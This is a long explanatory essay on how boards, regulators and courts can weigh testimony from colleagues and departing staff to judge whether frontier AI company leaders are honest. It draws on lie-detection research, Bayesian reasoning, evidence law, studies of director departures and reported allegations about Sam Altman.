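# Using testimony from colleagues and former employees to judge whether AI leaders can be trusted

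## Who judges AI leaders, and what their colleagues can add

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At each, a few people decide what the company builds, how much testing it does before a release and what it tells the public about the dangers. Outsiders see little of this directly, so much of what they know about these leaders' honesty comes from people who have worked with them, such as executives who resigned, researchers who signed letters and directors who gave evidence in court. Their statements about a leader are testimony, whether made in public, in confidence or under oath.

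Suppose two senior colleagues of a chief executive tell a director that the chief executive cannot be trusted. The director did not see the conduct they describe, the chief executive denies it, and either acting on a false accusation or ignoring a true one could do great harm. The director, like anyone who receives testimony, must decide how far it should change their opinion and whether that is enough to act on.

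People use "cannot be trusted" for everything from fraud to bad manners, so the phrase needs a definition. For the purposes of oversight, a trustworthy leader tells the truth to those entitled to it, keeps commitments and accepts oversight. A chief executive owes the board a full answer about a safety test, for example, but does not owe one to a competitor. Accepting oversight means letting the people with the power to check a leader use that power, even when they decide against the leader. Skill and likeability are separate matters, since an excellent fundraiser can mislead a board and an abrasive manager can be honest.

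The best-documented case is OpenAI's. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. One director, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had sent others a memo alleging a pattern of lying. Investors and staff looked for an obvious offence and found none. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was reinstated less than five days after his dismissal. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for the new board.

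### Who can act on the answer

A company's board has the most direct power, since it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board was unusually free to use this power in 2023. Fortune (2023) explained that the directors answered to no shareholders and that Microsoft could not give them orders, despite having invested billions. The board had legal authority throughout, but it could not keep employees or money from going elsewhere.

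OpenAI has since changed its structure. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. A worried colleague can formally go to either board, but their membership largely overlaps. Neowin reported that when the company restructured in 2025, every Foundation director, including Altman, also took a seat on the Group board. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined OpenAI's board in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its own board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He attends the Group board as a non-voting observer, which creates a small separation between the boards because at least one overseer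 does not also help run the business.

At Anthropic, most of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. The trust's power over a chief executive is therefore indirect, since it picks directors who could dismiss them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account written shortly before the company sold shares to the public, listed seven board seats: four for the trust to fill, two held by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are among the founders, and one for a director elected by investors. One of the trust's seats was vacant, which left six directors, three of them the trust's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie, so on the face of the rule he would have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over him. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check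 what would happen if the trustees and the shareholders disagreed.

Anthropic's shares were trading on the stock market by 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but buying them gives investors little control. The company's filing created five classes of common stock and put one on sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, so nobody can outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That majority covers general shareholder business, while the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees and the directors they choose are therefore the audience that matters for testimony about an Anthropic leader.

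At the other three companies, it is harder to find an internal body that could remove the person at the top. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management. That management answers in turn to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held just over half of Alphabet's votes in its 2025 filings. Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, where he is chairman and chief executive. Elon Musk founded xAI, merged it into SpaceX and controls the merged company. A Meta director who came to distrust Zuckerberg could resign, object or speak out, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the director. Colleagues who doubt these leaders will probably achieve more by going to an outside body.

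Investors are one such body. They can refuse money, attach conditions to it or sell their shares, and those with votes can use them where they count. Some have other ties to the company. According to Zinner, Google, which competes with Anthropic, bought about $10 billion of its shares in the offering, and Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. These investors have leverage that a small shareholder lacks, but they also have reasons to keep the relationship friendly.

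Regulators can demand documents, impose conditions and in some cases issue fines. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with it before it restructured. Courts can compel people to testify, award damages or order a company to change its conduct, but only once somebody with standing brings a case. Legislators can summon witnesses and write laws, but they can't dismiss a chief executive. Their usual remedy is a rule for the whole industry, which would still be useful if the present leaders were honest but their successors were not.

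### Why colleagues are worth hearing

The evidence that boards can judge a chief executive's honesty by questioning them in person is poor, though many would prefer this method. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether a stranger was lying, on the spot and without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of honest statements for lies. Judges who could see but not hear the speaker did no better than chance.

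Two further findings give directors reason to doubt their own ability to spot a lie. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, as an honest chief executive fighting for the job does. Experience doesn't seem to help either. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that in later work by the same pair, judges with professional experience were no better at catching lies than novices. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine suggests this is because some people come across as honest and others don't, and for most people the impression has nothing to do with whether they are telling the truth, which favors charming leaders over awkward ones.

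For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they discovered it. Junger, Koning and colleagues report the figures in *In their own words* (2023). Information from third parties exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unprompted confessions 8%, while combinations of methods exposed many of the rest. Students discovered only 14.9% of the lies while the liar was speaking. 60.3% took more than a day to discover, including 39.7% that took more than a week.

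Colleagues fit this pattern well because they are third parties, often have the documents, and are still around a month later when the facts come out. If a chief executive tells the board that a safety panel has approved a product, the panel's members know whether it did. A manager who was promised staff or computing power in March can see in June whether it came. Colleagues can also compare what a leader told different people, which no single listener can do. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, both compiled private records about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that journalists who read them described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Only insiders can notice such an accumulation, if it exists. Both men went on to start their own AI companies, which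 a reader of the records also has to consider.

Park and colleagues studied only lies that students had already discovered, mostly told by friends, partners and family, so the 32% is a share of discovered lies, not of all lies. No chief executives took part. Later studies mostly agree with the main finding. Across four of them, 82% of the signs that gave lies away came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself, according to Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People \[Try to\] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*. But Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, got the opposite result from 70 students, who cited behaviour more often than evidence even when describing lies they had really caught. Memory may partly explain this, since people widely believe that liars' behaviour gives them away and may recall events to match.

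Experiments, which don't depend on people's memories, support the same conclusion as Park's survey. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight in which judges who could only watch the speaker were right 57% of the time, while judges who also knew something about the situation were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, judges who only watched the speaker were right 51% of the time, those who also knew whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and those who knew only the incentives were right 97% of the time. Watching the speaker appears to have made judges who knew the incentives less accurate. Real incentives are rarely so clear-cut, and I would not expect anything like 97% in a boardroom.

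Background information improves judgment because it is more reliable than the statement being judged, but a colleague's testimony is not guaranteed to be. Colleagues can misremember, know only part of how a decision was made, or want the leader's job. However, they can give a board details to check, such as a date, a message, or the name of someone else who was in the room. Demeanour may first make a listener suspicious, but it doesn't provide anything to check.

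### Five kinds of testimony

The people who judge a leader hear colleagues' views through several routes. For each route, it helps to know who started it, who hears the colleague's account, and what consequences the colleague would face for a false statement.

| Kind | Who starts it | Who hears it | What a false statement costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departure | The employee, or a company that forces the exit | Colleagues, then often the press | Leaving costs pay and perhaps shares, but many leavers state no reason that could be false |
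| Open letter | A few organisers, who collect signatures | The public, the board, lawmakers | Some reputation, spread over all who sign |
| Whistleblower account | An insider who suspects wrongdoing or danger | A regulator, a board or a reporter | Possibly a career, and legal protection if the insider knew it was untrue |
| Reference | The person deciding, who asks for it | That person, usually in confidence | Little, unless someone checks |
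| Sworn evidence | A party to a case, or an investigator | A judge or jury, and hostile lawyers | Possible prosecution for perjury |

The people who risked most, according to the last column, aren't necessarily the most believable. Calling someone a liar can damage the accuser's own reputation, particularly if the accusation is mistaken (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016), and this is some reason to take accusations seriously. But honest and dishonest accusers face many of the same risks. A risk makes testimony more reliable to the extent that it is greater for false statements than for true ones. Perjury law creates such a risk when someone can prove the lie. Reprisals mostly don't, because a company that freezes out every critic punishes the accurate ones too. This reduces the amount of testimony without making what remains much more truthful.

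Who starts the exchange affects what testimony leaves out. A whistleblower chooses the subject, while a referee or a court witness answers questions and can stay silent on the rest. In court, the lawyers asking the questions also want to win. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others, for example, Musk accused them of betraying the company's non-profit mission. When Altman took the stand in 2026, Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility with testimony from Sutskever, Toner and the former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and went on to testify that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. The oath gave the former colleagues' statements more weight than gossip,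 but the selection of statements was not neutral, since Musk was paying the lawyers who chose them and owned a competitor.

### What one accusation is worth

A director still has to decide how much all this should change their opinion. The likelihood ratio helps by measuring how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

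Suppose the claim is that the chief executive misled the board about a particular safety test. Before hearing from anyone, the director puts the chance that this is true at 20%, which is a prior of 1 to 4 when written as odds. A colleague then reports that it is true. The director thinks a colleague in this position would make such a report in 30% of cases where the claim was true and, through error or malice, in 10% of cases where it was false. The report is therefore 3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is 3 chances in 7, or about 43%.

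At 43%, the claim is still more likely false than true, so the director has no grounds to announce a finding. But few directors would leave such a claim unexamined at those odds, and asking for the test records takes little effort.

The same calculation shows that demeanour is weak evidence. On Bond and DePaulo's figures, observers judge 47% of lies to be lies, but also 39% of truths, so a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the director watches the chief executive deny the claim and thinks the denial is a lie, the probability rises from 20% to 23%. If the denial seems sincere, it falls to 18%. Those figures come from strangers judging strangers. A director who has known the chief executive for years might do somewhat better, but would have to do much better to match the evidence from one reasonably placed colleague.

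The 3 in the example is a guess, as such numbers usually are. The method is still useful because it makes the director estimate both how likely the accusation would be if the leader were guilty and how likely it would be if the leader had done nothing wrong. Most people who hear a serious accusation consider only the first, and a detailed, angry account always seems likely if the leader is guilty. If a rival would have made the accusation either way, the ratio is close to 1, however vivid the story, and the director's view should barely change. The ratio might be 5 or 10 when an admirer of the leader reports the same thing reluctantly and damages their own standing by doing so.

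## Turning doubts about character into claims that can be checked

The director's calculation worked because the claim concerned one safety test. It wouldn't work for "the chief executive is dishonest", because honest people tell some lies and dishonest people mostly tell the truth, so almost any story about a leader is consistent with either. The accusation also includes nothing specific that the director could look up or the leader could answer.

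A claim that a director can check gives the date, what the leader said and to whom, what was true at the time, what the leader knew, and what followed, including whether anyone relied on the statement and whether the leader corrected it. "The chief executive lies about safety" might become: "On 3 March the chief executive told the board that the panel had approved the release. The panel did not meet until 10 March. An email of 1 March had given the chief executive the date of that meeting. The board voted for the release." Any of these details can be wrong even if the others are right. For instance, if the email went only to an assistant, the statement was still false but may not have been a lie.

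The best public material to practise on is The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, a 16,000-word article for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how he does business. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the article. Two of the many incidents the article covers show how much claims differ in how easily anyone can check them.

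### The computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", an amount of computing power potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes the account.

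About six people had earlier told Fortune (2024) that the team never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so a director can't assume that the four sources and these six are ten different people.

The two percentages are shares of different things, so comparing them directly, which gives a shortfall of tenfold or more, is misleading. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its announcement spread this over four years. The sources gave a share of the company's total computing power, which was growing. Suppose that total had doubled since the promise. If OpenAI meant to deliver equal parts each year, the team was due 5% of the old total in a year, or 2.5% of the new one, and 2% would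 be a small shortfall. If OpenAI meant to hand over the full fifth at once, the team was due 10% of the new total and got very little of it. The allocation records and the plan behind the 20% figure would probably show which of these is closer to the truth.

Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic, according to Farrow and Marantz. Her reported reply matters more than the exact percentage because it concerns what people at the company knew. If senior staff knew in July 2023 that OpenAI would not deliver, the pledge was false from the start, whereas if they found out later, OpenAI broke a promise it had meant to keep. The reply also counts against the lenient arithmetic, since a couple of per cent a year would have been realistic. The remark does not show what Altman knew. He had argued for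 creating the team, but accusing him personally would require evidence that he expected the company to fall short.

People did rely on the pledge. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

### The safety panel

In December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, which the company released three months later. Helen Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users train the model further for particular tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that the panel, a joint committee with Microsoft, had approved only one of three features.

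This claim needs much less interpretation than the pledge. A panel has either approved a feature by a given date or it hasn't, and the directors who heard the claim were entitled to a correct answer. Toner could check it without judging Altman's sincerity or choosing between feuding colleagues. Her request caused her little trouble beyond some awkwardness, and a board could avoid even that by asking for the document behind every safety assurance, so that asking wouldn't imply suspicion.

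The documents could not show what Altman believed. He may have known that two of the three features lacked approval, been told that all three had passed, or heard about one approval and assumed the rest. Farrow and Marantz do not give his explanation of this statement. The board could have narrowed the possibilities by asking who had briefed him and reading the messages. A later dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed safety approval would make an honest mistake less likely, if the accounts of both incidents are accurate.

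As Tasha McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Omissions like this are harder to check because there is no statement to compare with the record. The director has to show that the leader knew about the event at the time and that the board was entitled to hear about it without asking. A written list of events that the chief executive must report would make the second point much easier to prove.

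### When a false statement is not a lie

A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to accept it. Showing that a statement was false is therefore not enough to show that it was a lie, and people who have worked with Altman disagree about what he believed and intended.

Some former colleagues describe exaggeration. Mark Jacobstein, who worked at Altman's first company, Loopt, told Hagey that Altman blurred the line between what he thought he might accomplish and what he had already accomplished. The tense of a statement helps separate the two. Investors discount "we will have this by spring" because they know it is a pitch, but they can't sensibly do the same with "the panel has approved this", which reports something that has either happened or not.

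Other cases look more like changed plans. In late 2022 Altman wrote to a doctoral student at Berkeley that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars to research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions, perhaps through a prize. The student took leave and joined OpenAI. By the spring Altman had stopped mentioning the prize and wanted an in-house team instead. "Thinking of" is not a promise, so on these facts he changed his mind, even though the student had made a career decision based on the idea. He would have been dishonest if he had already dropped the plan when he described it, or if he let the student keep relying on it after he dropped it.

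Altman explains his shifting commitments in general as adaptation to a field where "things change extremely quickly". This is a serious defence on the computing pledge, since a company can promise resources in good faith and then need them elsewhere. It doesn't explain the statement about the safety panel, which concerned something that had already happened.

Altman says that he used to be "too much of a conflict avoider". Farrow and Marantz report that he assured some researchers that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, would have less authority over them, while separately agreeing with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them thought it necessary. Altman disputes this description of the arrangement. Conflict avoidance may well be the motive for such behaviour, but it does not make untrue statements honest. Someone who knowingly makes incompatible promises to two colleagues to keep both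 happy has deceived at least one of them. The explanation can still help a board predict that the leader will be unreliable when the truth would start an argument, as bad news about safety often does.

Poor memory is harder to rule out. In 2019 Dario Amodei wanted to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it, in some circumstances, to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. He found that a draft deal let Microsoft block mergers. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this. The contract can show whether the provision was there, but only the people in the room can say whether Altman denied it.

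It is ordinary for a leader to forget one conversation from years ago. But honest lapses should sometimes hurt the person who makes them, so poor memory becomes a less plausible explanation if nearly all of a leader's lapses are convenient. Directors should apply this test carefully, because critics have little reason to record the lapses that hurt the leader.

Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, told the reporters that Altman is "not this Machiavellian villain" but is "too caught up in his own self-belief". If he believes his own pitches, as she thinks, many of his false statements were not lies. Another board member, unnamed in the article, called him "unconstrained by truth". Under either view, a board would want documents to support his assurances. Which view is right matters more for what the board does next, because a leader who deceives himself might work well under routine checks,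 while one who deceives others on purpose will look for ways around them.

Some evidence cannot help to choose between these explanations and should stay off the list of claims. People who took part in a call after Altman's dismissal say that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall the exchange and suggests he may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. A board member understood him to mean that he would go on lying, and no document could show which interpretation is right.

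### How well past conduct predicts later conduct

Even a proven claim is about the past, but a board wants to know whether it can rely on the leader next year. Psychologists have argued about such predictions for almost a century. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies that gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. The average correlation between two tests of honesty was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

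Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that such results were typical, and that measures of a personality trait rarely correlated above 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. His work helped to start situationism, the view that circumstances explain behaviour better than traits do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, the movement became prominent in psychology in the late 1960s and 1970s. Philosophers later took it up. Gilbert Harman doubted that character traits, as people ordinarily understand them, exist at all. John Doris took the milder view that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but seldom a general honesty that also extends to money and marriage.

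A board can use Doris's view even if it rejects Harman's. A leader who misstates safety approvals to directors may be scrupulous with auditors, so the leader's record in earlier board briefings is probably the best guide to the next one. Stories from the leader's private life or first company should count for less.

The main reply to the situationists is that a single act is a noisy measurement. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* recounts Seymour Epstein's 1979 finding that measurements of several kinds of behaviour and feeling become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. Rushton (1983) applied the same principle to twelve areas of research on development, including moral character, in which correlations had seemed negligible. William Fleeson later had students record their behaviour several times a day. Each student's behaviour varied a lot from hour to hour, but their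 averages hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson studied traits such as sociability and relied on the students' descriptions of themselves, so his results support the general point better than they support any forecast about honesty.

A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, shows how much averaging helps. If any two single occasions correlate at *r*, then:

Correlation between two averages of *n* occasions each = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

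A similar formula gives the correlation between an average of *n* past occasions and one new occasion. These are the results when *r* is 0.2, roughly Hartshorne and May's figure:

| Past occasions averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with one new occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

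The last column never passes 0.45, however long the record grows, so both sides of the debate can be right about the same children. From a long record, a board can learn a fair amount about how honest a leader will be over the next few years, but much less about whether the leader told the truth on a particular occasion.

The formula assumes that nobody chose the occasions because of how they turned out. Critics' files don't meet this condition. Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents on Altman and Brockman because those items worried them, so the collection can't show how often either man was straightforward. A board can do better by listing every safety assurance it received in the past year and checking them all. A false assurance means something different if it was the only one out of twenty than if it was one of nine.

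### How courts and financial regulators treat character

American courts mostly refuse to hear evidence about character, while British financial regulators require it. The table above partly explains why both positions are reasonable.

Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars the use of someone's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. Colleagues cannot testify that an executive is a liar to prove that the executive lied in one meeting in March. The official notes in the U.S. Code (2023) quote a California law commission's reasoning that such evidence "is of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial". The commission worried that jurors would reward good people and punish bad ones, regardless of what had happened. Simon-Kerr (2023), in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*, points out that the rules never define "character", which makes it less certain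 what they exclude.

Courts can still admit evidence of past acts for other purposes, such as proving that someone knew a fact or did not make a mistake. In a claim like the one about the safety panel, if an executive claimed to have misunderstood the approval process, an earlier email in which staff had corrected the same error might be admissible to show that the executive understood it. The rules also allow evidence of habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation, such as always taking the stairs two at a time. The drafters considered habit much more persuasive than character, but declined to specify how many instances establish a habit.

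Rule 405 governs how a party may prove character when character evidence is admissible. The drafters considered specific incidents the most convincing proof, but also the most likely to arouse prejudice, confuse people and waste time. The rule therefore reserves them mainly for cases where character is itself the issue, such as a lawsuit over lending a car to an incompetent driver. In other cases, witnesses give an opinion or describe a reputation, and the opposing lawyer may ask them about specific incidents. Rule 608 covers the character of witnesses and limits the inquiry to their truthfulness. It matters in a trial like Musk's, where Altman testified.

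In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires people in certain senior roles at financial firms to be "fit and proper". *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?*, a guide by the law firm Saunders, explains that a firm must be satisfied that a candidate meets this standard before it applies for approval. The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists honesty, integrity and reputation among the most important considerations, alongside competence and financial soundness. The assessment is meant, among other things, to make sure that firms follow the rules and to keep public confidence in finance. Because the FCA is deciding whether someone should hold a position of trust for years, it can use a long record to predict how that person will behave over those years, which is the kind of prediction such a record supports best.

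Under the guidance, dishonest conduct is always relevant, even outside work, but a firm need not investigate an allegation about someone's private life that is trivial or that it reasonably considers implausible. When someone has broken the regulator's conduct rules, the assessor weighs how serious and how recent the breach was, whether it was part of a pattern, how senior the person was, what they have done about it since and how likely they are to do it again.

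The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* adds matters to look into, including dismissal from a position of trust, resignation at an employer's request, and candour with regulators. If a British bank wanted Altman for such a role, it would have to consider his 2023 dismissal, along with his reinstatement and WilmerHale's review, but the dismissal would not automatically disqualify him.

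A board judging an AI leader can use both approaches at different stages. When deciding whether a particular statement was false, it should set the leader's reputation aside and look at the evidence about that statement. Once it has several findings, it can consider them together to decide whether the leader should keep the job. It must decide separately how sure it needs to be before acting.

### A sample claim sheet

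The sheet below uses Farrow and Marantz's reporting, except for the count of GPT-4 features, which comes from Hagey's account. The 2023 entry about equity refers to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran. None of the five entries establishes that Altman knew he was saying something false, so the last column mostly lists records that could show what he knew. A board's own sheet should also list the assurances that proved correct.

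| Date and statement | Audience | What was true | What Altman knew | What followed | Records to request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2019: denied that the Microsoft deal let Microsoft block mergers, by Amodei's account | Amodei | Amodei says he read the provision aloud from the text | Unclear; Altman does not remember the exchange | A colleague confirmed the provision to Altman, by Amodei's account | The contract, the drafts Altman received and the colleague's recollection |
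| December 2022: said that a safety panel had approved several GPT-4 features | OpenAI's board | The panel had approved one of three | Not established | Toner asked for documents and discovered the error | The panel's decisions and any briefing Altman received |
| December 2022: did not mention a release in India | OpenAI's board | Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review | Not established | An employee told McCauley | Messages to Altman about the release, and the board's reporting rules |
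| 2023: "I have no equity in OpenAI" | US Congress | He had no direct stake, but an indirect one through a Y Combinator fund | Not established; he later called the fund stake insignificant | He and others have since indicated that he may receive equity | The fund's holdings and his disclosures to the board |
| July 2023: OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured | Staff and the public | Four people put the team's share at 1–2% of the company's total; OpenAI disputes this | Not established; Murati reportedly called the pledge unrealistic | The pledge helped to retain staff, according to Leike; OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 | Allocation records and the plan behind the 20% figure |

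## What a departure shows

A colleague's resignation can be evidence for a board even if the colleague gives no explanation, because someone who expects a scandal or no longer believes the chief executive has a reason to leave that others lack. But people also leave for better pay, to start a company or because they are tired, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people leave when something is wrong. The best measurements of this come from research on company directors.

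### Directors who leave early

*Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) is a study of independent directors, who sit on a company's board without working for the company or having other close ties to it. An earlier version, a 2015 working paper, covers 16,497 directors at 2,282 listed US companies between 1999 and 2010. The economists compared the list of directors that each company sent to shareholders one year with the next year's list. They counted each missing name as a departure and found 7,154.

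Most of these departures were routine. Reaching 70 roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year. Directors were also more likely to leave if they had missed meetings or just joined another board, or if the chief executive had left.

To find the departures that such facts did not explain, Fahlenbrach and colleagues defined a surprise in three ways. The crudest counts every director who left before turning 70, which covers 56% of departures. The second uses a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age and other jobs, and counts a departure as a surprise if that estimate was above 75%. The third adds facts about the company, including its recent performance, so it mostly excludes directors whom a struggling company pushed out. The second and third each cover about 30% of departures.

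Surprise departures preceded trouble. These are the results under the third definition:

| Event in the following 12 months | Usual frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company corrects its past accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders file a class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Shares have an extremely bad month by the company's own standards | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
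| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

After adjustment for standard risk factors, the companies' shares also returned about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less per month than those of companies that had lost no independent director. When the companies announced acquisitions, investors' reaction was 1.7 percentage points worse. Operating income fell relative to assets. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no such pattern after departures that their model had predicted.

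These effects are real but small. If the chance of some bad event rises from about 19% to about 22%, the departure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which makes it no stronger evidence than a stranger's impression that somebody is lying. For corrected accounts, the event in the table closest to dishonesty, the ratio is about 1.3. A board should therefore be curious about one unexpected resignation but conclude little from it.

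The economists also had to explain why companies got into trouble after directors left. Directors may have seen the trouble coming and left to protect their reputations, which would make their departure evidence about the company. But losing a good director may itself have caused the trouble, and then the departure isn't evidence of what the director knew.

Deaths help to show whether trouble follows directors' departures because the directors foresaw it or because they left a gap on the board. A death leaves a gap without involving foresight, so if gaps cause trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 124 deaths in their sample and found no significant drop in operating performance afterward and no significant rise in bad events overall. They concluded that foresight was the better explanation.

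I think the conclusion is probably right, but the test is weaker than it sounds. When Fahlenbrach and colleagues repeated it using only sudden deaths, the estimated rise in bad events was 3.6 points, about the size of the original effect, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That result can't rule out that losing a director does harm. The evidence that directors foresee trouble is better for corrected accounts and lawsuits, where the estimated effect of a death was small and in the opposite direction. For extremely bad months in the share price, Fahlenbrach and colleagues accept that the departure itself may have been a cause.

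### The reasons that directors give

This statistical work is useful to a board because departing directors may not give their real reasons for leaving. *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the reasons directors gave for resigning with their companies' later performance. Directors were more likely to resign if they had strong reputations and if the company was about to do badly. The evidence also suggested that some of them hid the real reason behind a harmless one that nobody could check. Investors reacted badly to these resignations, but not strongly enough, probably because the stated reasons sounded innocent.

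Two unpublished versions of the study differ on how much a board can learn from how a resignation is explained. In one, Bar-Hava and colleagues found that the category of stated reason did not predict later performance, and that lawsuits became more common after resignations in every category. In the other, the same four researchers found that vague, uncheckable or missing reasons were associated with poor results both before and after the resignation. So a vague reason may be a mild warning or may mean nothing. Neither version gives a board reason to worry less when someone cites family or other commitments for leaving.

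Company filings very rarely attribute a resignation to open disagreement. American rules require a listed company to describe the circumstances when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at large American companies between 2016 and 2024, and found that companies had attributed four of them to disagreement. The pattern looks similar in India, where Banka and Chaliawala (2025) counted 22 independent directors over six years who voiced disagreements with management when they resigned. In the same period, more than 3,100 left for reasons other than retirement, death or the end of a term.

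Two of Eckstein and Granov's cases involve companies whose leaders also run frontier AI companies. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the filing mentioned no disagreement, but later reports described his frustration with Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month, saying he had no concerns about its leadership or financial reporting. Reporters later learned that he felt executives, including Musk, had ignored his worries about taking the company private. Thiel's complaint was about strategy, while Morton's, though not an accusation of lying, bears more on trustworthiness, because a chief executive who won't listen to the chief accountant may be resisting oversight.

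### What carries over to AI companies

The idea of a surprise departure applies well here, though I would not reuse the numbers. Each January, a board can write down how likely each senior colleague is to leave that year and why, then look more closely at the departures it didn't expect.

An independent director who resigns gives up a part-time role, whereas a researcher gives up a career at the company and perhaps a large shareholding. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) noted in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that directors who are also executives face a different choice, because leaving the board usually means losing their job. Investors seem to take such exits more seriously. *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama account of research on boardroom disputes, reports that share prices fell further when the director who left was an insider. By this reasoning, a researcher's resignation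 should count for more than an independent director's. However, AI companies compete hard for the same few people, so a senior researcher can often move to another well-paid job, and many do so without any complaint.

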